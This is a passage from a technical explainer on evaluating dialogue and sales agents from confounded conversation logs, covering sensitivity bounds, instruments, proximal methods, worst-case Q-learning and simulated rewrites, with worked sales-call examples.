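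Choosing the move with the better worst case would not have kept the sales firm from pushing, because the lowest possible sale rate for holding back, 0.15(1 + 1/Λ), is below the lowest rate for pushing at every value of Λ. It is safer to compare a new strategy with current practice. The firm's sellers sold to 40 percent of customers, and the firm can be sure that always pushing would match that rate only if it can rule out values of Λ above 5/3.

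### When the confounder acts at every turn

Namkoong and colleagues extended Rosenbaum's limit to sequences of decisions. In their example of moves that have no effect, the bias grows as Γ^(T/2), where T is the number of turns.

If each push reaches 54.5 percent of buyers and 45.5 percent of other customers, buyers are 1.2 times as likely to get it, and Γ is only 1.44. But 13 consecutive pushes multiply the odds that the customer is a buyer by 1.2¹³, or about 10.7. So if half of the logged calls with 13 pushes ended in a sale, buyers could make up only 8.5 percent of all customers.

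The researchers conclude that hidden confounding at every decision almost always leaves off-policy evaluation open to doubt. They therefore focus on problems where it affects one decision and the analyst knows which one. Their main example is sepsis treatment. When a patient arrives, doctors may decide whether to give antibiotics based partly on illnesses missing from the record, then follow standard protocols that use recorded measurements.

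Even for one decision, a bound that divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ is nearly useless, because it ignores the requirement that the weights average 1. Namkoong and colleagues instead train a model to predict how people who received one treatment would have fared under another, penalising overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. With Γ = 1, this gives the ordinary average. Larger values lower the prediction towards the worst case.

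They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, with up to five decisions each. Giving antibiotics at the start was truly better, and the simulated doctors' first decision had a Γ of 5. With the new bounds, they could show the benefit of antibiotics for any Γ up to 5.6, compared with only 1.75 for the crude bound. An analyst who knew that Γ was no more than 5 would have reached the right conclusion only with the new method.

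A second simulation, based on Kasari and colleagues' autism trial, compared giving every child the speech-generating device from the start with giving it later, and only to slow responders. The simulated clinicians favoured children who were more likely to benefit from the later switch. In one version, waiting was the worse strategy, but standard evaluation rated it better. The bounds at the true Γ of 2 correctly showed that confounding could explain this apparent advantage. In another version, waiting was better, and the bounds could establish this for values of Γ up to 4.2.

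The researchers also ran a version without confounding, and the threshold was 2.78 (1.32 for the crude bound). A threshold therefore measures how much confounding would overturn a result, not how much was present.

Some conversation logs may fit the one-decision case. A debt collector might read an account file, choose a repayment offer, and then leave the rest of the conversation to a program that sees only the text. The counselling example with the missing notes also fits, because the notes influenced only the second move. By the shortcut, the preference for a plan over listening holds up to Λ = 2 after disclosure (logged success rates of 80 and 60 percent), but only up to 1.25 after no disclosure (60 and 50 percent). The notes actually shifted the odds by a factor of 4, more than either threshold. A designer who calculated both thresholds would know that the preference after no disclosure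 deserved more suspicion.

An ordinary sales call is harder, because the seller hears the customer at every turn. Namkoong and colleagues say that allowing confounding at even two to five decisions would require new optimisation methods. They also found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps, because too few logged sequences matched the strategy being evaluated.

### Passing distractions and lasting moods

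Exponential growth can be avoided if the confounding is restricted. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the tightest possible bounds for a process that runs indefinitely, with confounding at every step. Their main assumption is that the confounder is "memoryless", which holds, for example, if chance produces a new hidden fact at each step, unrelated to earlier ones. They warn that without some such restriction, an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative".

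In one of their tests, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid while a hidden wind changes at random. The agent that produced the data could sense the wind and steered accordingly. In a simpler test, the hidden fact moved the probability of an action between 1/4 and 3/4, with an average of 1/2, so Λ was 3. The bounds for Λ = 3 contained the true value in every version of the problem they tried.

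Bruns-Smith developed bounds for processes that end, which suits conversations better, and explained why memory matters so much. If the confounder is new at every turn, the analyst can treat each turn as a separate problem. Working backwards from the end, the analyst calculates the lowest action value that the weights allow:

Q(h, a) = min over w of E[ w · V(next history) | h, a ],

where w stands for the possible weights and V is the worst-case value of continuing with the strategy under evaluation. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give a formula for this minimum. It mixes the ordinary average with the average over the worst 1/(1 + Λ) share of outcomes. The first gets a weight of b(a | h) + (1 − b(a | h))/Λ, and the second gets the rest. For pushing in the sales log at Λ = 5/3, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40,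 as before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the calculation as the usual one minus a penalty for the worst that the confounder could do.

An invented example shows the difference memory makes. Suppose a customer buys only after staying on the line through 13 pushes, and the log shows that 5 percent hang up after each one. Suppose also that sellers pushed about half the time, and that a hidden fact raised or lowered their odds of pushing by a factor of 1.2. If we ignore confounding, an agent that always pushes would sell to 0.95¹³, or 51 percent, of customers.

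If the hidden fact is a momentary distraction, new at every turn, the true rate of hanging up after a push is at most 5.5 percent, and the agent would still sell to at least 0.945¹³, or 48 percent, of customers. If it is a lasting trait, the same logged figures are compatible with a true sales rate of only 17 percent. This can happen if patient customers never hang up, everyone else eventually does, and sellers push the patient ones 54.5 percent of the time and the others 45.5 percent. The more pushes a call contains, the more likely the customer is to be patient, which keeps the logged rate of hanging up at 5 percent even though the impatient customers are leaving faster and faster.

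Bruns-Smith compared his bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues on four test problems, with confounding only at the first step. In one problem with 20 steps, the logged decision-makers scored −18.2, and standard evaluation estimated −15.7 for the new strategy. His lower bound was −16.0, so the new strategy still looked better. The lower bound from Namkoong and colleagues' method was −64.5, too low to show whether the new strategy was better. The gap was partly because the two methods limit different ratios. But even when he used the same number for both, Namkoong and colleagues' bounds remained unusable in two of the four problems.

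The narrower bounds are valid only if the confounder is new at each step, so this comparison doesn't make them the right ones to use. Bruns-Smith stresses that this assumption is unreasonable in much of medicine, where a hidden fact such as poverty rarely changes between visits.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that with a memoryless confounder and a Λ slightly above 1, the worst error of standard evaluation grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. With a lasting confounder, however, standard evaluation can fail badly even if the logged decision-makers ignored the confounder. It fails because the current state no longer contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. Keeping the whole transcript in the state prevents this failure, but it doesn't help when the speakers acted on the hidden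 fact.

Kallus and Zhou wrote that their assumption also covers some facts that never change, such as a patient's socioeconomic status. But in a later paper, Zhou and Bruns-Smith give socioeconomic status as an example of a confounder that generally violates the assumption, unless the record contains good substitutes for it.

### What newer bounds add

Several recent papers make the bounds tighter or easier to calculate. A bound is sharp if no tighter one is possible under the same assumptions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a sharp bound for a single decision with any number of possible actions, and estimates it with the lowest achievable variance. It also adapts the bound to assess whether a new strategy improves on current practice. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method covers many steps, but its bounds are sharp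 only with two possible actions.

In *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, Tan (2023) extends his own model to several periods, with a separate Λ for each. He doesn't require the confounder to be memoryless, so it could be a caller's lasting mood. But his results cover only fixed sequences of moves, such as pushing at every turn, so they don't apply to a dialogue agent that responds to the customer.

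Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, do cover strategies that respond. They need no Λ because they restrict how long the confounder lasts rather than how strong it is. It may affect one move and what happens immediately afterwards, but it can affect later events only through the recorded state. They prove that their bounds are sharp over any number of stages. Their examples of suitable confounders include a brief flare-up of symptoms, and they explicitly exclude lasting traits.

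Bounds without a Λ become very wide in long conversations. In the example with 13 pushes, the log records the result of a push only for the half of customers whom sellers pushed at a given turn. The other half might all have hung up if pushed, so the chance of staying on the line could be as low as 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 per turn. The sales rate could then be anywhere from 0.475¹³, or about 0.006 percent, to 72 percent.

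A firm might also consider a smaller change, such as asking its sellers to push slightly more often. Statisticians call this an incremental intervention, which multiplies the existing odds of a move. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (Shen, Bacak and Kennedy, 2026) gives practical estimates of the bounds for a single decision. For sequences of decisions, it shows that longitudinal data determine sharp bounds in principle, but researchers don't yet have practical estimators for them.

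### Which case fits a conversation?

Most of the hidden facts in conversation logs last for the whole conversation. A caller who is in a hurry at the start is usually still in a hurry five minutes later, and the customer file, the manager's instruction and the customer's budget don't change from turn to turn. A few influences are momentary, such as noise on the line or a child interrupting. A sigh is also brief, but it often matters because it reveals a mood that lasts much longer.

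Bruns-Smith and Zhou's definition of a memoryless confounder can include some lasting facts, because it requires only that the confounder have no further connection with the past, given the current recorded state. Suppose a customer is annoyed throughout a conversation and says so in the second turn. From then on, the transcript records most of the annoyance, and the hidden part may be little more than moment-to-moment variation. This is most plausible in written chats, where people have to put their mood into words, and much less plausible on the telephone.

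The same researchers propose testing whether adding earlier states improves a prediction of the next state from the current one. If it does, something from the past still matters, and the analyst can add more history to the state. If the problem remains, the researchers advise against using their method and recommend collecting richer data. In dialogue, the state usually contains the whole transcript already, so there is no earlier history to add, and the test can't reveal a lasting mood that the words don't show.

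Another disadvantage of conversations is that the limits on the weights are wider for moves that speakers rarely made, because the log directly records a move's results only in conversations where speakers made it. For a move that speakers made half the time, a Λ of 2 allows weights between 0.75 and 1.5. For a particular sentence that they almost never used, the same Λ allows weights between about 0.5 and 2. Grouping similar sentences into one move narrows the range, but the result then applies only to the group as a whole.

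Conversation length also matters. In a simple mathematical model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou found that the gap between the ordinary estimate and the worst case grows only with the logarithm of Λ. How it grows with the number of steps depends on how long each step's effects persist. If the effects fade, as when a customer soon forgets a remark, the gap grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If they build on each other, as they may when an insult sours the rest of the call, it can grow exponentially. This result assumes a memoryless confounder.

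### Estimating a plausible Λ

We can't estimate Λ from the log because the log doesn't record the hidden fact. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions. For example, a sales manager could ask staff how often they would push a customer who sounded eager, and how often they would push one who sounded doubtful, if the words so far were exactly the same. Answers of 80 and 20 percent would give the true Γ of 16, though people may not know how they make such choices.

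Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a way to choose Λ using variables that the log records. The analyst trains a model to predict the speakers' moves from all the recorded variables, then retrains it without one of them. The change in the predicted odds shows how much that variable influenced the speakers. In the researchers' medical example, smoking is the strongest recorded influence on treatment and shifts the odds by a factor of 3. A doctor who doubts that any hidden fact influences treatment more than smoking could set Λ to 3.

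With a transcript, a developer could leave out the last message, the price under discussion or the result of a database search, and measure how much each shifts the odds of the seller's action. But the strongest influences may be missing from the transcript precisely because they weren't in words. Suppose half of the customers in the sales log had asked about the price, and sellers pushed 60 percent of them and 40 percent of the others. Knowing whether a customer had asked would shift the odds of a push by a factor of 1.5. An analyst who assumed that nothing hidden mattered more would set Λ to 1.5, find it below the threshold of 5/3, and approve the pushy agent, even though the customer's voice had shifted the odds by a factor of 4.

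A better comparison would use recordings of a sample of calls. The developer could predict the sellers' moves from the transcript alone, then from the transcript and audio together. Comparing the two predictions would directly measure the influence of the voice, and only facts missing from both sources would remain unmeasured. The developer could do the same with customer files if the firm could recover them for some of the logged conversations.

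*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) uses the ratio of unmeasured to measured confounding as its sensitivity parameter, so a value of 1 means that the hidden facts matter as much as the recorded ones. Analysts usually compare the two only after the sensitivity analysis, and ignore the uncertainty in their estimate of measured confounding. Accounting for that uncertainty can make a result look more or less robust. The ratio is easier to interpret than Λ, but in a log of telephone calls it could be far above 1.

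For some logs, no finite Λ is large enough. The online retailer's agents, for example, had to refuse some requests from guests. If a log omitted the account type, accounting for it would raise the probability of refusing those requests to 1 and make the odds infinite. A clerk who never offers a booking when the database shows no match creates the same problem. Only the bounds that assume no limit on hidden confounding would apply, and recording the missing fact would be far more useful than any of them.

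### Is the choice of Λ arbitrary?

One objection to sensitivity analysis is that an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing Λ. A developer who wants to deploy an agent can pick a small value, and a critic can pick a large one. The calibration methods don't fully answer this objection, because they assume that hidden influences resemble recorded ones.

Analysts usually report the threshold instead of choosing a value for Λ. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest plotting a strategy's worst-case value against Λ, so that readers can see where it falls below the value of current practice. If the strategy stays ahead until Λ = 10, a critic has to argue that a hidden factor changed the odds of a move tenfold. Supporters of a strategy that falls behind at 1.25 have to argue that the speakers barely used anything outside the transcript. Standard off-policy evaluation also assumes a value for Λ. It sets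 Λ to 1, meaning no hidden confounding, which is the least believable value for most human conversations.

Readers still have to judge whether a given threshold is high, and a low threshold is easier to interpret than a high one. A threshold of 1.25 is a good reason not to trust a strategy, because what sellers and counsellors hear routinely sways them by more than that. A threshold of 5 is reassuring only to someone who has grounds for believing that the speakers were swayed by less. It must also have been calculated with the right assumption about how long the confounder lasts, because a threshold calculated for momentary distractions is of little use when the confounder is a mood that lasts for the whole call.

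Kallus and Zhou recommend using such bounds to decide where to investigate further, collect more data or run a randomised trial, not as a replacement for these. For the sales firm, a threshold of 5/3 would justify a 746-call trial before letting the agent push everyone.

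## Can confounded logs still yield the right strategy?

Sensitivity analysis can show the sales firm that it shouldn't trust its log, but not whether to push customers. To find the right strategy, the firm needs something the log doesn't contain. It might look for a chance event that changed what sellers did for reasons unrelated to the customer, or for other evidence of what the sellers heard. It might also train an agent to plan for the worst case, or change the data it trains on.

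### The other person's last remark as an instrument

A random instruction on a seller's screen works as an instrument because it changes the seller's move, is unrelated to the customer's readiness to buy, and affects the sale only through the move. Old logs rarely contain such an instrument. The end of a shift is one candidate, because the telecommunications firm's salespeople kept calls shorter then. The comparison within shifts on the crisis line uses similar chance variation, but the variation is in which counsellor a person reaches rather than in individual replies.

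The other speaker's previous move is another candidate, and it is available in every dialogue. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) builds a method on it. The paper models a conversation as a cooperative game in which Alice, a person, and Bob, a chatbot, take turns, with Alice asking the questions. Bob's private information is his weaknesses, which are missing from Alice's data. In a sales call, Alice would be the seller and Bob the customer, and the private information would be the customer's readiness to buy.

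Bob's last move influences what Alice does next, as an instrument should. It also happened before Bob's current private information arose, so Fu and colleagues assume that the move and the information are unrelated, given what Alice has on record. An instrument should also affect the outcome only through Alice's next move, and they acknowledge that this requirement fails. For example, a chatbot's answer can please or annoy a customer directly, whatever the next question is.

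To make up for this, they restrict what the hidden fact can do. It may raise both the chance of a push and the chance of a sale, as readiness does in the sales log. But it can't make pushing work better on the customers whom sellers prefer to push, which rules out sellers who are good at spotting customers who respond well to pressure. It also can't change how strongly a remark sways the seller in a way that correlates with the outcome.

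If the effects of the two moves simply add up, the calculation is short. Let A be 1 for a push and 0 otherwise, let B be 1 if the customer has just asked about the price, and let Y be 1 for a sale. Within each group of calls,

Cov(A, Y | B) = θ · Var(A | B) + C,

where θ is the true effect of a push and C is the confounding. Any direct effect of the price question is the same for every call in a group, so it drops out. Under the restrictions, C is the same in both groups, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

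θ = [Cov(A, Y | B = 1) − Cov(A, Y | B = 0)] / [Var(A | B = 1) − Var(A | B = 0)].

Suppose a quarter of customers ask about the price, whether or not they are ready to buy, and hearing it lowers the chance of a sale by ten points. Sellers push 95 percent of ready customers who ask and 75 percent of those who don't. For customers who aren't ready, the figures are 35 and 15 percent. Pushing still lowers the chance of a sale by ten points. An ordinary instrument calculation would count the harm done by the price as an effect of pushing, and estimate that effect at −60 points. In the formula above, the covariances for customers who ask and those who don't are 0.05225 and 0.05025, and the variances are 0.2275 and 0.2475, so θ = 0.002/−0.02 = −0.10, which is correct.

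The estimate depends entirely on that difference of 0.002. Matching the precision of the 746-call randomised trial would take about 450,000 logged calls. If sellers pushed 60 percent of customers after the question and 40 percent otherwise, the two variances would be equal and the formula would give no estimate.

Fu and colleagues also let the effect of one player's move depend on the other's. This adds an unknown, and their theorem applies only if the resulting equations have a unique solution. They further assume that the part of the reward that depends on neither player's move averages zero in every recorded situation. This assumption doesn't hold in sales. In the original example, 45 percent of customers would buy if the seller always held back, and a firm can't subtract this baseline without already knowing it.

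### A caller whose problem doesn't go away

The argument also requires Bob's private information to be fresh at each step. Some sensitivity bounds make this "memoryless" assumption, but it is doubtful here for the same reason. A caller with a broken router has the same broken router at every turn, and it affects both the last remark and everything that follows.

In the sales example, suppose that 40 percent of ready customers ask about the price but only 10 percent of the others do. A quarter of all customers still ask, and nothing else changes. The formula now gives an estimate that pushing raises the sales rate by 15 points. Because ready customers are more likely to ask, the two groups contain different mixes of customers and C no longer cancels. This happens even though the question comes before the push, because the customer's readiness influences both.

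The paper's own example has this problem. A chatbot's weaknesses come from its training and don't change between one answer and the next.

Free text would be difficult for the method even without this problem. In theory, the method's error shrinks with the number of conversations n at the rate n^(−α/(2α + 2ς + d)), where α measures how smooth the unknown functions are, ς how hard the equations are to solve, and d the number of features that describe the situation. With α = 2, ς = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 256 times as many conversations. With 100 features, it takes 2⁵³ times as many, and numerical summaries of text often have several hundred. The method also chooses the best strategy for both players, which makes sense if Bob is a chatbot but not if he is a customer, because a firm can't choose its customers' replies.

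The main text of the 2022 paper is entirely theoretical. In 2025 Fu and colleagues published a revised version in *Management Science*. Its abstract describes a video recommendation system instead of a chatbot and reports a simulation study, but no test on recorded dialogues. The idea is therefore untested on the kind of data that first motivated it.

### Two traces of the same hidden fact

A lasting hidden fact leaves traces elsewhere, which helps the analyst. Proximal methods use two such traces, called proxies, to stand in for the unrecorded fact.

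Suppose the firm asks sellers to tick a box if a customer sounds interested, just before they choose whether to push. They tick it for 90 percent of ready customers and 40 percent of the others. Separately, the firm's website shows whether the customer looked at the price page that morning, which 70 percent of ready customers and 20 percent of the others did. Sellers can't see the website data. Neither trace reveals who was ready, but together with the moves and sales from the original example they produce this pattern:

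| Seller's move | Box ticked? | Had viewed the price page | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes | 65% | 55% |
| Push | No | 40% | 30% |
| Hold back | Yes | 38% | 38% |
| Hold back | No | 22% | 22% |

When sellers pushed, the sales rate was ten percentage points below the share of customers who had viewed the page, whether or not the seller ticked the box. When sellers held back, the two figures were equal. Because readiness affects both page views and sales, the same relation must hold for any mix of ready and unready customers, including the firm's customers as a whole. Of all the firm's customers, 45 percent had viewed the page, so the sales rate would be 35 percent if sellers pushed everyone and 45 percent if they always held back, which are the true rates.

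The general method looks for a "bridge function" g that turns the second proxy W into a prediction of the outcome:

E[Y | A = a, Z = z] = E[ g(W, a) | A = a, Z = z ] for every z, and then E[Y(a)] = E[ g(W, a) ],

where Z is the first proxy. In the example, g for a push is 0.9 if the customer had viewed the page and −0.1 if not. The second value is impossible as a probability, but only the averages have to make sense.

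Ordinary adjustment for the tick would not have been enough, because the tick is only a rough record of what the seller heard. The adjusted sales rates are 46 percent for pushing and 32 percent for holding back. Proximal methods don't need an accurate record. They use the tick to compare groups with different mixes of customers, and the page views to measure how much the mixes differ.

They do require each trace to meet certain conditions. The tick may be linked to the seller's move, but it must carry no information about the sale beyond what readiness and the move already explain. The page view must be connected to the tick and the move only through readiness. That condition would fail if the firm's software let sellers see who had visited the website. Both traces also need enough detail. A yes-or-no trace can stand in for a yes-or-no fact, but not for five degrees of interest.

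A trace like the tick, such as an earlier remark that influenced the seller, is easy to find in the transcript. A trace like the page view is much harder to find there, because sellers respond to whatever customers say. It probably has to come from elsewhere, such as website records or a questionnaire that the seller never saw.

### Pooling several incomplete logs

The traces a firm needs may be spread across different places. One call centre might record sellers' ticks and another the customers' website visits, while the agent will work in a new chat service that has no log yet. In October 2026 work, Liao and colleagues address this kind of problem by drawing a causal diagram and marking which mechanisms may differ between each source and the setting where the agent will work. For example, if the customers differ but people with the same history respond to an offer in the same way, the analyst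 can carry over the response but not the mix of customers.

Their framework then removes the confounding from each source using an instrument, a pair of proxies, or a negative control, depending on what that source provides. A negative control is a variable that the move can't affect or that can't affect the outcome, so any association exposes confounding. For a single decision, the problem becomes a system of equations for bridge functions like the one above, and the method chooses the strategy that does best in the worst case across the solutions that fit the data. In a linear model with a fixed number of features, the chosen strategy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it.

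For sequences of decisions, the practical version assumes that each new situation is a linear function of the previous one plus normally distributed noise. Liao and colleagues report numerical experiments that support the framework. A customer's next sentence is far from a linear function of the previous one, so the result is more useful to a dialogue designer for deciding which records to keep than as a program to run.

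### Planning for the worst in video games

The video-game researchers who hid the opponent in Pong didn't look for extra variables. Li and colleagues changed the learning rule instead, so that a program gives credit to a move only as far as the expert's choices support it. In the notation used for Q-learning, the new rule is

Q(s, a) = b(a | s) · (average reward + γ · average value of the next state) + (1 − b(a | s)) · (lowest possible reward + γ · value of the worst next state).

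The rule is ordinary Q-learning if the expert always chose action *a* in situation *s*. If the expert chose it a tenth of the time, the rule uses the worst case for the other nine-tenths.

They tested it on twelve Atari games, hiding parts of the screen that the expert program used, such as a radar display or half of a boxing ring. They scaled the results so that random play scored 0 and the expert, which had access to the full screen, scored 1. After a million steps of training, ordinary deep Q-learning from the expert's games averaged 0.10. A version with a memory scored 0.09, and one that learned from its own play on the partly hidden screen scored 0.13. The new method averaged 1.04 and beat the expert in seven games. In Pong it won by 21 points, the maximum, while ordinary Q-learning lost by almost as many.

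The same rule would fail on the sales log. It scores each move by its lower bound allowing for unlimited confounding, which is 25 percent for pushing and 15 percent for holding back, so the agent would still push everyone.

The expert's skill probably explains much of the difference. Multiplying by b(a | s) favours moves that the expert made often, and in these games those moves were good even for a player who couldn't see the whole screen. Li and colleagues also chose to hide parts of the screen that a player could do without. They note that in Pong, returning the ball is enough to have a chance of scoring. The main comparison doesn't include a program that only imitates the expert, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about outcomes. The researchers add that the program practising by itself begins to learn after about three million steps, so its low score partly reflects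 the short training.

A speaker has far more possible moves than an Atari player, who has at most 18. If a seller could choose among 1,000 equally likely sentences, the rule would value each one at a thousandth of its logged sales rate, and the worst-case assumption would hide nearly all the information about which sentences worked. Designers could apply the rule to a few broad moves, such as pushing and holding back, but the sales example shows that this doesn't guarantee the right answer.

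#### Using the best case as a hint

A companion paper, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), replaces the worst case with the best case, which gives an upper limit on how good each situation could be. The method uses this limit to guide a program that later learns by trial and error, not to choose a strategy directly. It adds φ(next state) − φ(current state) to every reward, where φ is the limit, so the program gets a small bonus for reaching promising situations. Over a whole episode, the bonuses cancel in a way that leaves the best strategy unchanged.

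Their first example is a robot that walks along a hallway and may be stable or unstable. The true value of being stable is 5.5, against 5.0 for being unstable. The robots in the data sensed the right step size, but the data doesn't record it. In data from a competent robot, both conditions appear to be worth 10. In data from an incompetent one, being stable appears to be worth −42 and being unstable −23, so a learner guided by these figures would avoid stability. The upper limits computed from the same two datasets are 9.5 for being stable and 9.0 for being unstable. Both are too high, but they correctly rank being stable above being unstable.

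In a second set of tests, a program crosses a grid with patches of lava while a wind it can't sense blows it off course. Some of the data came from another program that could sense the wind and took a dangerous northern route only when the air was still. Because the data don't record the wind, that route looks safe. Logs from a salesperson who jokes only with customers who sound cheerful could mislead in a similar way. In three lava mazes, hints based on the ordinary estimates slowed learning because the learner kept trying the dangerous route. With hints based on the upper limits, it settled on the best strategy sooner. In an open grid without lava, the upper-limit hints were no better than the others.

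This is a safer way to use a confounded log than the others, because a bad hint slows learning but doesn't change the strategy the program eventually learns. But the program has to learn in live conversations, which firms use offline methods to avoid. The tests also used small grids, where the program could keep a separate entry for every square and move.

The mathematics in both papers assumes that the hidden confounder is redrawn at random at every step. The position of an opponent's paddle in Pong doesn't change that way, so the method worked in at least one case outside its theory. It is unclear whether it would also work when the confounder is a customer's mood.

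### Recording what the speaker saw

The most reliable fix is to record the missing fact, such as the customer's readiness, in the log. This helps even if the agent can't hear the customer's voice, because its designers can average the results for ready and unready customers and learn that an agent that treats everyone alike should hold back.

A rough record may not be enough, however. Suppose the firm's software labels each customer as ready or not, with 90 percent accuracy and random errors. After ordinary adjustment for this label, pushing still appears to raise the sales rate by four points. With 95 percent accuracy, pushing appears to lower the rate by two points. The software needs to be about 93 or 94 percent accurate for the analysis to get the direction of the effect right, because sellers acted on what they heard, and the label misses part of that.

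For a new log, the work is mostly record-keeping. The firm can save the audio, the account page as the seller saw it at each turn, the results of every search, and the instructions in force that day. These copies have to date from the time of the conversation. A customer file opened a month later may show that the customer has since bought the product, and a model trained with that file would learn to predict the sale from a record of it.

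Old logs are harder to repair. A firm that kept the recordings can still measure tone and pauses, but it can't recover a manager's spoken instruction or an account page that the system has since overwritten.

### Rewriting the conversation

Another way to change the data is to add invented dialogue. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that it is easier to see what someone should have said after reading how the conversation went. The paper applies this idea to two sets of human dialogues: the charity appeals in which guilt preceded fewer donations, and 1,053 conversations in which one person supports another through a personal problem.

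The method first has GPT-3.5, a language model, read a complete dialogue, identify three places where the persuader or supporter could have done better, and write a new line for each. The program picks one at random, cuts the dialogue there and inserts the new line. A second language model, trained on the original dialogues, then writes the rest of the conversation for both speakers. GPT-3.5 estimates the donation or the improvement in mood, using a few real dialogues as examples. The researchers repeat this until they have five times as much data, then train a fairly small model on all of it with offline reinforcement learning.

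Language models without the extra training gave simulated replies that were too agreeable and too formal, which made every new line look like a success. Even the trained model tended to answer like an average person, so the researchers trained another model on the least successful quarter of the dialogues and sometimes used it to play a difficult partner.

Fifteen people then talked with the agents. In the charity task, they could give away up to $2 and keep the rest. The new agent raised 57 cents on average, compared with 52 cents for an agent trained on entirely invented conversations and 31 cents for one that imitated the most successful quarter of the human dialogues. The standard deviation was 75 cents, so the five-cent lead could easily be due to chance. When GPT-3.5 played the donors in 400 conversations per agent, the new agent raised 85 cents and the next best raised 64. Hong and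 colleagues attribute the larger gap to the fact that half of these simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical.

In the support task, the strength of people's negative feelings fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale with the new agent, compared with 1.4 for the next best agent. Participants rated the new agent's helpfulness at 4.2 out of 5, and no other agent exceeded 3.4. The results suggest that the method produces a better agent than imitation, though fifteen people per task are too few to establish how much better.

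#### Does the simulator inherit the bias?

A model trained on a log learns what usually followed each move. Hong and colleagues describe its output as counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the speaker had said something else. That description is correct only if no hidden fact influenced both the speaker's choice and the reply.

On the sales log, it would greatly overestimate how well pushing works. Suppose the rewriting model replaces every "hold back" with a push. Pushes succeed half the time in the log, so the simulator would turn the 500 rewritten calls into 250 sales. But only 100 of those customers were ready to buy, and pushing all 500 would have produced 60 + 40 = 100 sales. Once added to the original data, the rewritten calls would appear to confirm it, and generating more would repeat the error.

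As in self-delusion, the simulator treats the inserted line as evidence about the customer, although a program wrote it without hearing the customer. The simulated customer also isn't the person in the log. GPT-3.5 may suggest a line because the donor later mentioned having children, but the simulator is given only the conversation up to that point and may continue it with a donor who has no children.

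The bias in this study was probably modest. The people in both datasets communicated in writing, so most of what guided a persuader or supporter is in the text the simulator receives.

A language model that never saw the log wouldn't reproduce the sellers' habits from it, but it has its own faults, such as the agreeableness the researchers noticed. A better simulator for the sales firm would draw a customer's readiness at random, in the right proportions, then keep it fixed whichever move the program tried. Building one requires some record of readiness, or new randomised data on how customers respond.

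### Checking offline scores against live tests

In work published in September 2026, Meta compared its log-trained score with later randomised experiments. The score often ranked models of different capability in the wrong order, but a formula fitted to past experiments corrected this.

The formula worked mainly by correcting for the fact that people use stronger models more than the logs suggest. When Li and colleagues at Meta removed the models' capability levels from it, the reversals came back. In 78 comparisons between models of the same level, it scored 66.7 percent on F1, which combines how many of its definite predictions were right with how many of the clear effects it found. The original score reached 63.0 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. So the correction fixed one large, recognisable error but did little for the finer choices that developers make most often,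 such as between two sets of instructions for the same model.

The formula still did better than the alternatives. On 157 comparisons from seven experiments, it scored 72.4 percent. Five other methods in use at the company, including language models acting as judges, scored between 0 and 46.7 percent.

The other result comes from 130 comparisons in six experiments, where the researchers let a simulated user continue each test conversation and scored the assistant's later answers too. F1 rose from 68.2 percent with no continuation to 81.9 percent with three simulated turns, then fell to 76.2 percent with eight. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three turns added only 6.6 points, with a plausible range from −6.7 to 23.7. Short simulations may therefore help choose which versions to test, but longer ones seem to drift from what real people do.

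A sales firm could try the same kind of correction. It would run small trials of a few moves, compare each result with the estimate from the log, and use the differences to adjust the estimates for moves it hasn't tested. But a correction that is right for pushing might be wrong for offering free delivery, because sellers may listen for different things before making that offer.
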